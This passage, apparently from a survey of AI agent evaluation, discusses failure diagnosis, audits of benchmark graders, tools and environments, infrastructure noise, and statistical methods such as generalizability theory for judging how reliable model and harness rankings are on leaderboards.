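Labels would be especially useful for showing whether agents fail because they lack knowledge or because they carry out tasks badly. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) may bear on this question. It tests eight agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with eight runs per agent on each task.

GPT-5.2 passed 23.0 per cent of its runs, but passed 40.0 per cent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that agents have the necessary capabilities but are inconsistent. Saying that the failures mostly come from execution and orchestration, not from missing knowledge, would go further than that conclusion.

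The data don't support that claim, because Vidgen and colleagues never labelled the causes. They sorted the runs by outcome:

| | Passed | Ran out of steps | Met no criteria | Met some criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 3.2% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 2.7% | 40.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 29.8% | 47.1% | 19.1% |

Running out of steps looks most like an orchestration failure, but a model that doesn't know how to value a company may also keep trying until it has used all 250 steps. Vidgen and colleagues attribute these cases to a mixture of limited reasoning, inefficient planning and orchestration. Running out of steps was common for Kimi K2 Thinking, but it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the two best agents' failures.

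The other two categories don't separate the causes either. An agent that meets no criteria may have used the wrong legal test or opened the wrong file. 92 of the tasks have only one criterion, so any failure on them counts as meeting none. The grader also receives only the output and a log of what the agent changed, not the steps of the run.

When the same agent passed a task on some runs and failed it on others, the passed runs used about six fewer steps. Vidgen and colleagues think this is because they avoided unproductive loops, but an agent that happens to start with the right idea may also need fewer steps. Inconsistency can come from shaky knowledge, as when a model is unsure which of two accounting rules applies and picks a different one each time. GPT-5.2 failed 60 per cent of the tasks on every run, so inconsistency can't explain those failures.

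In at least one scientific field, the evidence suggests that agents fail because they lack knowledge. *EpiBench* (2026) tests agents on data about how cells regulate their genes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, both in the Pi harness, each passed 39.0 per cent of attempts. In failed runs, agents often found the right files and computed useful intermediate results, but lacked the scientific judgement that the particular type of experiment required.

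### From the first error to the cause

A careful label can show where a run first went wrong, but correcting that step might not have made the run succeed, because a second, independent error may remain. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81 per cent of the transcripts in TRAIL, another dataset of labelled agent runs, contain more than one error.

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, assuming that later actions also change as needed to be correct. Meeting this definition shows that the task was still solvable after the correction, but not that this agent would have solved it.

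To find out, an evaluator has to correct the step and let the agent continue, as in the repair tests of failure labels described earlier. One successful continuation is not enough, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. In APEX-Agents, 937 of the 3,840 agent-task pairs had both passes and failures in eight runs. The evaluator should therefore restart the run several times from just before the error, with and without the correction, and compare the two pass rates.

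## Audits of the benchmark's own tools, environments and graders

Correcting an agent's step and rerunning it makes sense only if the agent was at fault. Faulty environments, tools and graders also cause some failures and some passes. Researchers look for these faults by auditing the benchmark: they check its tasks, tools and graders instead of measuring an agent.

Suppose an agent truly completes a share p of the items. The grader wrongly rejects a share r of its correct results and wrongly accepts a share a of its incorrect ones. Then

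Observed score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

Systems 1 and 2 in the invented example both complete 60 per cent of the tool-heavy items. If r is 10 per cent and a is 5 per cent, both score 56 per cent. An evaluator who measured r and a in an audit could recover the true 60 per cent, but the two systems would still be tied. Audits can establish whether a score supports the claims based on it, but not which part of the agent caused the remaining failures.

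### A checklist applied to ten benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a result if and only if the agent completed the task.

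The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues turns these conditions into specific checks, such as whether each task starts in a clean environment and whether the grader accepts a correct answer in different words. A third part covers how benchmark developers report their results. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the flaws they suspected. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. They chose the ten for popularity and variety, so the results don't show how common such flaws are among benchmarks in general.

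One of the ten, OSWorld, tests agents that operate a computer. In its Chrome section, many graders find the relevant part of a web page by its position or label in the page's code. The websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the best open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28 per cent of 46, this is the largest drop the broken tasks could cause, and it assumes that the agent would have passed all of them.

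The customer-service benchmark τ-bench can overstate an agent's ability. In 38 per cent of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks. It scores 38 per cent on the airline tasks, more than the 35 per cent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

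That makes the 35 per cent hard to interpret. GPT-4o could have completed anywhere from none of the tasks that required an action, if all its passes were on the forbidden requests, to 56 per cent of them (35 out of 62), if none were. Reporting the two groups separately would show where in this range its score falls, without changing any tasks.

The size of the error varies widely. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, overstated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent. They estimate that KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, overstated them by 31 percentage points, because its random tests varied the numbers in the input but never the input's shape.

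### Mismatches between the parts of a task

The parts of a task can each look sensible but not fit together. The Danish branch item requires an answer in dollars, but the database stores amounts in kroner. If someone copied the reference answer directly from the database, the grader would reject every correct conversion.

*AgentSuite* (Suh and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces COBA, an automated audit that looks for such mismatches. It compares each task's user request, tools and environment, expected answer or actions, and scoring rules with one another. Fixed rules catch some inconsistencies, and a language model helps review the rest. Suh and colleagues report that COBA agreed closely with expert reviewers on widely used benchmarks, found problems that people tend to miss, and identified flawed tasks that could change how models compare.

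Automated audits need checking as well. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested their audit against known faults. Under their strict standard, the audit had found a known fault only if a single repair would fix both that fault and the problem the audit reported. A looser standard also accepted a different problem in the same area. A language model made these judgements, so the audit's measured accuracy depends partly on that model.

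Experts can also review the grader's decisions directly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the grader on 92, or about 19 per cent. The effect on a model's score could be much smaller than 19 points, because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel out in the average. But a developer who reads the failed runs to find out what to fix would still be studying some runs that had succeeded.

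An audit should therefore come before labelling failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) first separates broken tasks and wrongly rejected results from genuine failures in 150 public runs. It then diagnoses the genuine failures with labels adapted from MAST, a list of failure types for multi-agent systems.

### Tools that don't do what they advertise

Audits often assume that a simulated tool works. For example, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in reference answers, graders and environment settings. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines this and two other audit schemes, which have 27 categories of fault between them. None of these categories covers a tool that reports a change it never made.

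To find such tools, Bellibatlu and colleagues treated each tool's description as a contract. A person or a language model first turned the description into precise conditions, such as "the phone line must be active". A program then recorded the state of a fresh environment, called the tool, recorded the state again and checked whether the change met the conditions. Someone confirmed each suspected defect by reading the tool's code. Finally, the team traced which tasks had graders that relied on the affected data.

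They examined 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defective tools and one fault in a grader. Each benchmark had one main type of defect that contradicted something the agent could read:

| Benchmark | What the agent reads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (clinical records) | The change to the record succeeded | No record changes |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | A phone line must be active before the agent can add data to it | The tool also adds data to suspended lines |
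| AgentDojo (tool use and security) | The agent can set whether a scheduled payment recurs | The tool can turn recurrence on but not off |
| MM-ToolSandbox (tool use with images) | The agent can choose the order of a list | The tool ignores the choice |

The design of MedAgentBench, which uses a simulated electronic health record, affects what its published score means. By design, agents' requests do not change any records. The paper discloses this, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. After each write request, the harness returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully". The grader treats that message as evidence that the write happened and checks the contents of the request. For the 150 tasks that involve a write, no grader reads the record afterwards.

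The 12 models in the MedAgentBench paper scored between 0 and 71 per cent on these tasks. The scores measure whether a model wrote the right request, which takes medical knowledge and correct arguments. They don't show that an agent reliably updates patient records. The missing write could even penalise good orchestration, because an agent that rereads the record to check its work will find the old contents and may conclude that it failed.

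Bellibatlu and colleagues consider the simplification harmless if the agent can read about it, so the designers could fix the fault by changing the message, without changing the records.

To test whether the grader could detect the phone-line defect, the auditors added steps to the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks so that the agent suspended the line before adding data and reactivated it afterwards. The grader passed all 1,120 runs with the defective tool and failed all of them with a repaired tool that refused to add the data. The grader therefore rewards a step that the tool's description forbids. But none of the original reference solutions triggers the defect, and the experiment didn't measure how often real agents do, so the effect on published scores is unknown.

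A clean result from this method is weak evidence that a tool works. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults in the tools, their program detected 11 of the 44 faults it could score. In most of the other cases, the contract covered the fault but no test call triggered it. People had found most of the original defects by reading code, and the program mainly confirmed them.

The program found one defect that nobody had suspected, in AgentDojo's calendar tool. According to the tool's description, a cancelled event will no longer appear, but the event stays in the listings. An agent that checks its work may cancel it again, and a reader of the transcript could mistake this for a pointless loop. At least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 tools that change data do not behave as described.

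### Known submissions run through the grader

A grader probe tests the grader without running any agent. The evaluator submits work of known quality, such as a correct result, an empty one and an invented one, and checks whether the scores match. Yonghong Zhang and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, with three different outcomes:

| Submission | ComtradeBench | τ-bench (retail) | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
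| Correct | 0.987 | 1.0 | Passes |
| Empty | 0.648 | Passes 5 of 115 tasks | Fails |
| Invented or altered | 0.987 | 0.0 | Fails |

ComtradeBench's original grader, which was replaced in the 2 × 2 experiment, gave almost two thirds of the points to a submission with no records. It also deducted 0.398 from a correct set of records when the report contradicted them.

τ-bench's grader gave full marks to a run that had passed before and none to the same run with one altered database entry. Its weakness is in the tasks that require no change, which an idle agent passes. These make up 4 per cent of the retail tasks, far fewer than in the airline set, so the score of an idle agent has to be measured separately for each set.

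A probe of the grader for BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, used five submissions for each of 400 items. Across all 2,000 decisions, the grader passed every correct call and failed every faulty one. This shows that it applies its specification consistently, but not that the specification includes every valid call, because the correct submissions came from that same specification. Bhat and colleagues' audit of benchmarks including BFCL can find errors that this probe would miss, because their experts could judge a grader's decision against the task itself.

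Yonghong Zhang and colleagues use these results to limit the claims each score can support. ComtradeBench's original score shows only how well an agent's report meets the format. A τ-bench score measures a model together with its harness. A BFCL score shows that a model writes valid calls, which may still fail when a real tool runs them. The researchers treat a score as evidence about the model alone only if the harness and grader meet the conditions described earlier and the run can be reproduced. They count anything they didn't test as "not probed" rather than as a pass.

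They also classified the graders of nine benchmarks. Six mainly compare the outcome with a known answer or state, and only ComtradeBench grades form alone. But they ran submissions through only four of the graders and classified the other five from their code, which is weaker evidence.

### CORE-Bench Hard, rescored

In CORE-Bench Hard, agents must reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in shared harnesses, first reported a score of 42 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Within about a week, a new harness and a corrected grader raised the score to 95 per cent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) is the team's account of the change, and its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the exact scores. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages.

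| Claude Opus 4.5 | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent harness, original grading | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code harness, original grading | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code harness, corrected grading | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Claude Code and noticed errors in the grading. The team checked the findings, regraded eight answers as correct and removed one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. (The counts imply a net gain of seven passes, one fewer than the number of regraded answers.)

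Some of the errors came from how the team allowed for rounding. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the variation between runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only in a distant decimal place. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one reading.

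These errors mattered little when agents were weaker, so a grader that was adequate for one generation of models may underestimate the next. The original grader rejected about 7 of Opus 4.5's 42 correct results, which makes r about 17 per cent and lowered the agent's score by about 16 points. At the same rate, an agent that solved 20 per cent of the tasks would lose only about 3 points. The rate probably rose too, because the team found that Opus 4.5 often used valid methods they had not anticipated.

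The rise from 42 to 95 per cent can't be divided exactly between the harness and the grader. The 36-point gain from the harness compares two runs under the original grading, and the leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run. Some of CORE-Agent's 26 failures may also have been correct answers, so regrading them could change the gap between the harnesses.

The new harness also didn't help every model:

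| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Each score comes from one run of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could be due to chance. The 16-task gain for Opus 4.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. The audit corrected the score, but the team still doesn't know what caused the gain. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

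### Memory and computing limits

The computer that runs the test can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's first setup stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the official leaderboard's setup allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

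Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8 to 0.5 per cent of tasks, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Most of that gain did not come from the agent completing tasks that had previously crashed.

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent, but any change in the success rate was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory.

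In one task, for example, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code for the task. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Either approach can be reasonable, and the limit determines which one passes. The failure could look like poor planning in the transcript, although the same plan succeeds on a larger machine.

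The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their setups. Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

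Infrastructure can also change which items are scored. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. Each model's score on all 500 could therefore fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23.

The Terminal-Bench team (2026) has since corrected such faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks for version 2.1. Nine had depended on outside resources that later changed, and eight had given at least one valid approach too little time or computing power. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, including one that asked for one dialect of a database language but tested for another. Most of the agents the team compared scored higher after the repairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 per cent. Agents also solved every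 previously unsolved task at least once.

Such repairs make old and new scores hard to compare. From version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team numbers its releases by what evaluators must do with earlier results. If the tasks, tools or resource limits change, evaluators must rerun the agents. If only the grader changes, they can regrade the saved runs, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid.

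## Statistical analysis of leaderboards

Even when every grader is sound, a leaderboard can be hard to interpret because it lacks results for some combinations of model, harness and task. In a fully crossed design, every model runs in every harness on every task, as in the controlled harness grid described earlier. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also uses this design. Its test framework, Corral, varies the model and the harness independently on a fixed set of tasks, so a reader can directly see what each contributes. Public leaderboards are usually only partly crossed, because developers submit the combinations that interest them and some runs cost too much.

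Suppose model A scores 60 per cent in one harness and model B scores 70 per cent in another. Either the model or the harness could explain the gap. A third model that ran in both harnesses can help separate the two effects. If it scored 50 per cent in A's harness and 65 per cent in B's, then B's harness seems to add 15 points relative to A's. B would then have scored about 55 per cent in A's harness, which puts A ahead. This estimate assumes that the difference between the harnesses is the same for every model.

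### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. Before this, evaluators had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks, so most published comparisons between the models also compared different harnesses.

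HAL tests some benchmarks in two harnesses. SWE-bench Verified Mini consists of 50 real software bugs, and Kapoor and colleagues ran it both in SWE-Agent, a harness built for such tasks, and in a generalist harness that works on many benchmarks. These are six of the twelve settings they tested:

| | Generalist harness | SWE-Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | 54% | +12 |
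| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 50% | +24 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 12% | 46% | +34 |
| o3, medium effort | 0% | 46% | +46 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 6% | 54% | +48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6% | 0% | −6 |

With SWE-Agent, o3 fixed 23 of the 50 bugs, but its generalist-harness score alone would suggest that it couldn't fix software at all. Claude Opus 4.1 leads o4-mini by 36 points in the generalist harness and ties with it in SWE-Agent. The table also shows that a single linking model can give an unreliable estimate of the difference between harnesses. Switching from the generalist harness to SWE-Agent raises o4-mini's score by 48 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12, but slightly lowers DeepSeek R1's.

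The better harness can also depend on who made the model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, while most OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. GPT-5 trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by 8 points in Browser-Use but led it by 5 in SeeAct.

Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so small differences in these results could be chance, although a difference of 24 bugs out of 50 is very unlikely to be. HAL also lacks results for some combinations, including Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, which the team didn't run because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

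### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers have long faced a similar problem. When several examiners mark several essays by each pupil, the marks vary because some pupils write better, some topics are harder and some examiners are stricter. Interactions also matter, as when one examiner particularly likes one pupil's style. Researchers can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source and then predict how much a ranking would change with other essays and examiners.

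A test harness (the tool interface and orchestration around the model) that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that suits some models better than others can. Adding more tasks doesn't correct this bias if they all use the same harness, whereas testing each model with several harnesses helps.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agents, with models in place of pupils, tasks in place of essays and harnesses in place of examiners. For one benchmark, the reliability R of a ranking of models is

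R = m / (m + a/t + b/h + e/(t × h))

- **m** is the variance between models: how much they differ on average across tasks and harnesses.
- **a** is the model-by-task variance: how much a model's relative standing depends on the task.
- **b** is the model-by-harness variance: how much its relative standing depends on the harness.
- **e** is the residual, which covers chance variation between runs and anything peculiar to one model on one task in one harness. The two can't be separated when each combination runs only once.
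- **t** and **h** are the numbers of tasks and harnesses.

R is 1 when the ranking depends only on lasting differences between models and 0 when it doesn't depend on them at all. All the variances are measured on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. On this scale, the statistical model fixes e at about 3.29.

As an illustration, let m be 1, a and b 0.5 each, and e 3.29:

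| Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 0.79 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 6 | 17 | 102 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.91 |

With two harnesses, b/h stays at 0.25 however many tasks the evaluator adds, so reliability can't exceed 1/1.25, or 0.80. Spreading about 100 runs over six harnesses gives higher reliability than any number of runs on two.

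The formula omits the average strength of a harness because a harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. This holds only if all the models run in the same harnesses. On a partly crossed leaderboard, where they don't, a model can rank high just because it was tested in a strong harness. R therefore describes a balanced test with the estimated variances, not the leaderboard's raw ranking.

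### Reliable for systems, less so for models

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs come from a later, larger set of HAL data, which covers nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models (each reasoning-effort setting counts as a separate model). The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor-Index, a collection of difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from existing benchmarks.

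They calculated reliability separately for models and for whole systems (a particular model in a particular harness). Differences between harnesses count as part of what the benchmark is measuring for systems, but as a source of error for models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
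| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

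Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 across the benchmarks when they rank systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 when they rank models. A company choosing between the tested systems can therefore trust these rankings far more than someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking most on τ-bench Airline, by 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, it would raise reliability by 0.005.

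Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two harnesses. The estimate would be about 0.64 in the illustration above, with 50 tasks. In the real data it ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, where Claude and OpenAI models tended to suit different harnesses, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

Changing the harness also changes which tasks an agent solves, even if its total score hardly changes. Using data pooled from all nine HAL benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84 per cent probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. They could not determine whether average strength varies more between harnesses or between models.

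A reliable score can still be wrong. CORE-Bench Hard ranks models most reliably, but the audit described earlier found that its original grader rejected correct results. If a grader penalises the same model in every harness, the formula counts the penalty as a real difference between models. A ranking can also be reliable when the scores are not. A harder set of tasks may lower every model's score by 20 points without changing their order, but a model could then fall below a buyer's required pass rate of 50 per cent. Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of the scores themselves was near zero for several benchmarks.

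SciCode's high value also warrants some caution because every model in the data scored below 10 per cent, so none solved more than six of the 65 problems. The difference between one solved problem and four is large in log-odds, but it rests on only three problems.

### Pooling benchmarks

For leaderboards meant to rank models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

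Their variance estimates show why. The variance between models is about 0.61. The model-by-benchmark variance is 0.27, the model-by-harness variance is 0.13, and a further 0.30 comes from models that suit a particular harness on a particular benchmark. With one benchmark, one harness and a very large number of tasks, reliability would be

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

With nine benchmarks, the 0.27 and the 0.30 are each divided by nine, which gives a reliability of 0.76. Both figures are close to the published ones. The 0.13 stays the same because adding benchmarks doesn't add harnesses. With a single harness, reliability could therefore reach only about 0.82, even with unlimited benchmarks.

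Pooling can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would give a reliability of 0.71. As a check, they drew 500 random subsets with 15 tasks per benchmark. The subset rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but individual models moved by about four places on average. The top model was the same as in the full ranking in 83 per cent of subsets.

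The pooled estimates also correlated better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of HAL scores did (mean rank correlation 0.79 versus 0.46). But each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements was clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Separate abilities for model and harness

Generalizability theory estimates how much models and harnesses vary. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, instead give each model and each harness its own ability score. They adapt item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that an agent solves a task is

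P = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the model's ability is 1.0, the harness's is 0.5 and the difficulty is 1.5, the sum is zero and the agent has a 50 per cent chance. A harness with an ability of 1.5 would raise that to 73 per cent. Once the abilities are known, the formula can predict the results of a combination that nobody has run.

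To test this, Ge and colleagues hid the results of some agents, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They used only agents whose model and harness each appeared elsewhere in the data. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a successful run receives a higher prediction than a failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
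|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate, ignoring the agent | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus harness ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| One ability per agent, fitted with the hidden results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The predictions are good, but much of their accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. The first row uses no information about the agent and still reaches about 0.85. Adding the two abilities closes 80 to 90 per cent of the gap between the first row and the last. No real forecast could match the last row, because it uses the answers.

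The formula has no interaction term, so each harness shifts every model by the same amount in log-odds. The HAL results contradict this, since SWE-Agent helped o4-mini greatly and DeepSeek R1 not at all. The formula's good predictions don't show that the assumption is right, because the test is not very sensitive to how the two abilities are combined. On SWE-bench Verified, in a slightly easier test that hid individual results, adding the abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller gave 0.937. A formula can therefore predict most individual outcomes well and still be wrong about which of two close models benefits more from a harness.

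Ge and colleagues warn that model and harness abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models together with specialised harnesses. Their method also can't handle a model or harness that is missing from the data. They could test the split between model and harness on only two of their four benchmarks, because the other two ran every model in one fixed harness.

The formula is most useful to an evaluator as a starting estimate. Before a new combination had attempted any tasks, the formula estimated the agent's ability about as accurately as results from ten randomly chosen tasks would have.

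### Few harnesses and missing combinations

All of these estimates are based on few harnesses. Each HAL benchmark has two or three, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark. Two or three examples are too few to reliably estimate how much harnesses vary in general.

Sometimes very few models ran in more than one harness. Hardy and colleagues count 13 models and 14 model-harness combinations on USACO, a benchmark of programming contest problems, so only one model ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, their counts imply that only two of 24 models did. Kapoor and colleagues chart twelve settings in both harnesses on that benchmark, including those with gaps of more than 40 points, so Hardy and colleagues' later analysis seems to lack many of the most informative runs.

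Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results from one τ-bench harness because its built-in examples included items from the test. Hardy and colleagues list a harness of the same name among their three for τ-bench Airline. If their data include the discarded runs, the leak may have affected their figures for that benchmark, including the maximum gain of 0.097.

The results depend more on the statistical method when data are scarce. Hardy and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which starts with an assumption about which values are plausible (a prior) and updates it with the data. On AssistantBench, this method attributes 18 per cent of the variation to average differences between harnesses, while a comparable method without priors attributes none. They prefer the Bayesian method because it quantifies the uncertainty of its estimates, which is often large. For example, the estimated agreement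 between harnesses on Online Mind2Web could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577.

Shi and colleagues tested each model in the shared harness Terminus-2 and in its own company's harness, so no Claude model ran in Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code. If GPT models do better in Codex than in Terminus-2, no statistical method can determine from these data whether Codex is a better harness for any model or only for the models it was built for. Using a prior to estimate results for the missing combinations doesn't add evidence about them.

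The choice of models matters here, as in the harness comparisons, because m is smaller when the models are close in ability. A benchmark that ranked an older, more varied group of models well could fail to separate today's leaders, even if its tasks stay the same.

### A steady ranking with a hidden cause

Even if these problems were solved and every model ran in every harness, the analysis would separate the model from the harness, but not model knowledge from skill with tools. A model that lacks facts and a model that writes faulty tool calls can get the same low ability score. The harness's score also mixes different causes, since a harness may be strong because of its tool descriptions or its retry rules.

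In the invented example, the mixture formula gives systems 1 and 2 the same score for any mix of items. Pooling nine benchmarks would make the tie more certain, but a developer would still not know which system needs a better interface and which needs better orchestration.

Pooling scores across benchmarks can remove useful information. If a model does well on benchmarks that mainly need knowledge and badly on those that mainly need tools, the difference appears as model-by-benchmark variance. An overall ranking averages out this variance as error, but it may be the best evidence in the data for a developer trying to find the fault.

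HAL's transcripts contain more information about causes than its scores do, but counting errors in them isn't enough to show why runs fail. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the transcripts for failed tool calls. On SciCode, it found at least one in 98 per cent of failed runs and in every successful run, counting a run as successful if it solved any part of the problem. The presence of a failed call therefore can't explain why some runs succeeded and others didn't. On AssistantBench, obstacles such as a crashing browser appeared in 56 per cent of failures and 2 per cent of successes. This difference is a much stronger sign of a cause, but the team could not confirm it without removing the obstacle and rerunning the task.

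Evaluators could also use these statistics for diagnosis, for instance by giving every model the same tasks with two versions of the tool interface while keeping the orchestration fixed. A large model-by-interface variance would then show that the models differ in how well they cope with a change of interface. Existing leaderboard results can't be used to estimate this variance if every entry used the same interface.

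## What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers cannot tell from a score of 70 per cent which tools the agent had, how much history the harness kept or how many runs crashed. Evaluators have this information, and several recent proposals set out what they should publish with the score.

### The Harness Card

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, a form that describes the harness in seven layers. They filled in a short version for the full harness from their own coding experiment:

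| Layer | What to disclose | Entry for the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker containers; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | List of tools, style of description, error format | Task-relevant tools only; minimal descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; old steps summarised; BM25 search for five earlier steps |
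| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries, rollback | Three attempts with growing pauses; can go back three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full traces; ten checkpoints kept |
| Verification | Parser, output checks, self-checks, tests | Self-checking; full output validation; anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | A list of permitted tools |

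Readers can compare two cards side by side to see how much changed between harnesses. The minimal and improved harnesses in that experiment differ in five of the seven layers, including the context limit, which fell from 200,000 to 32,000 tokens.

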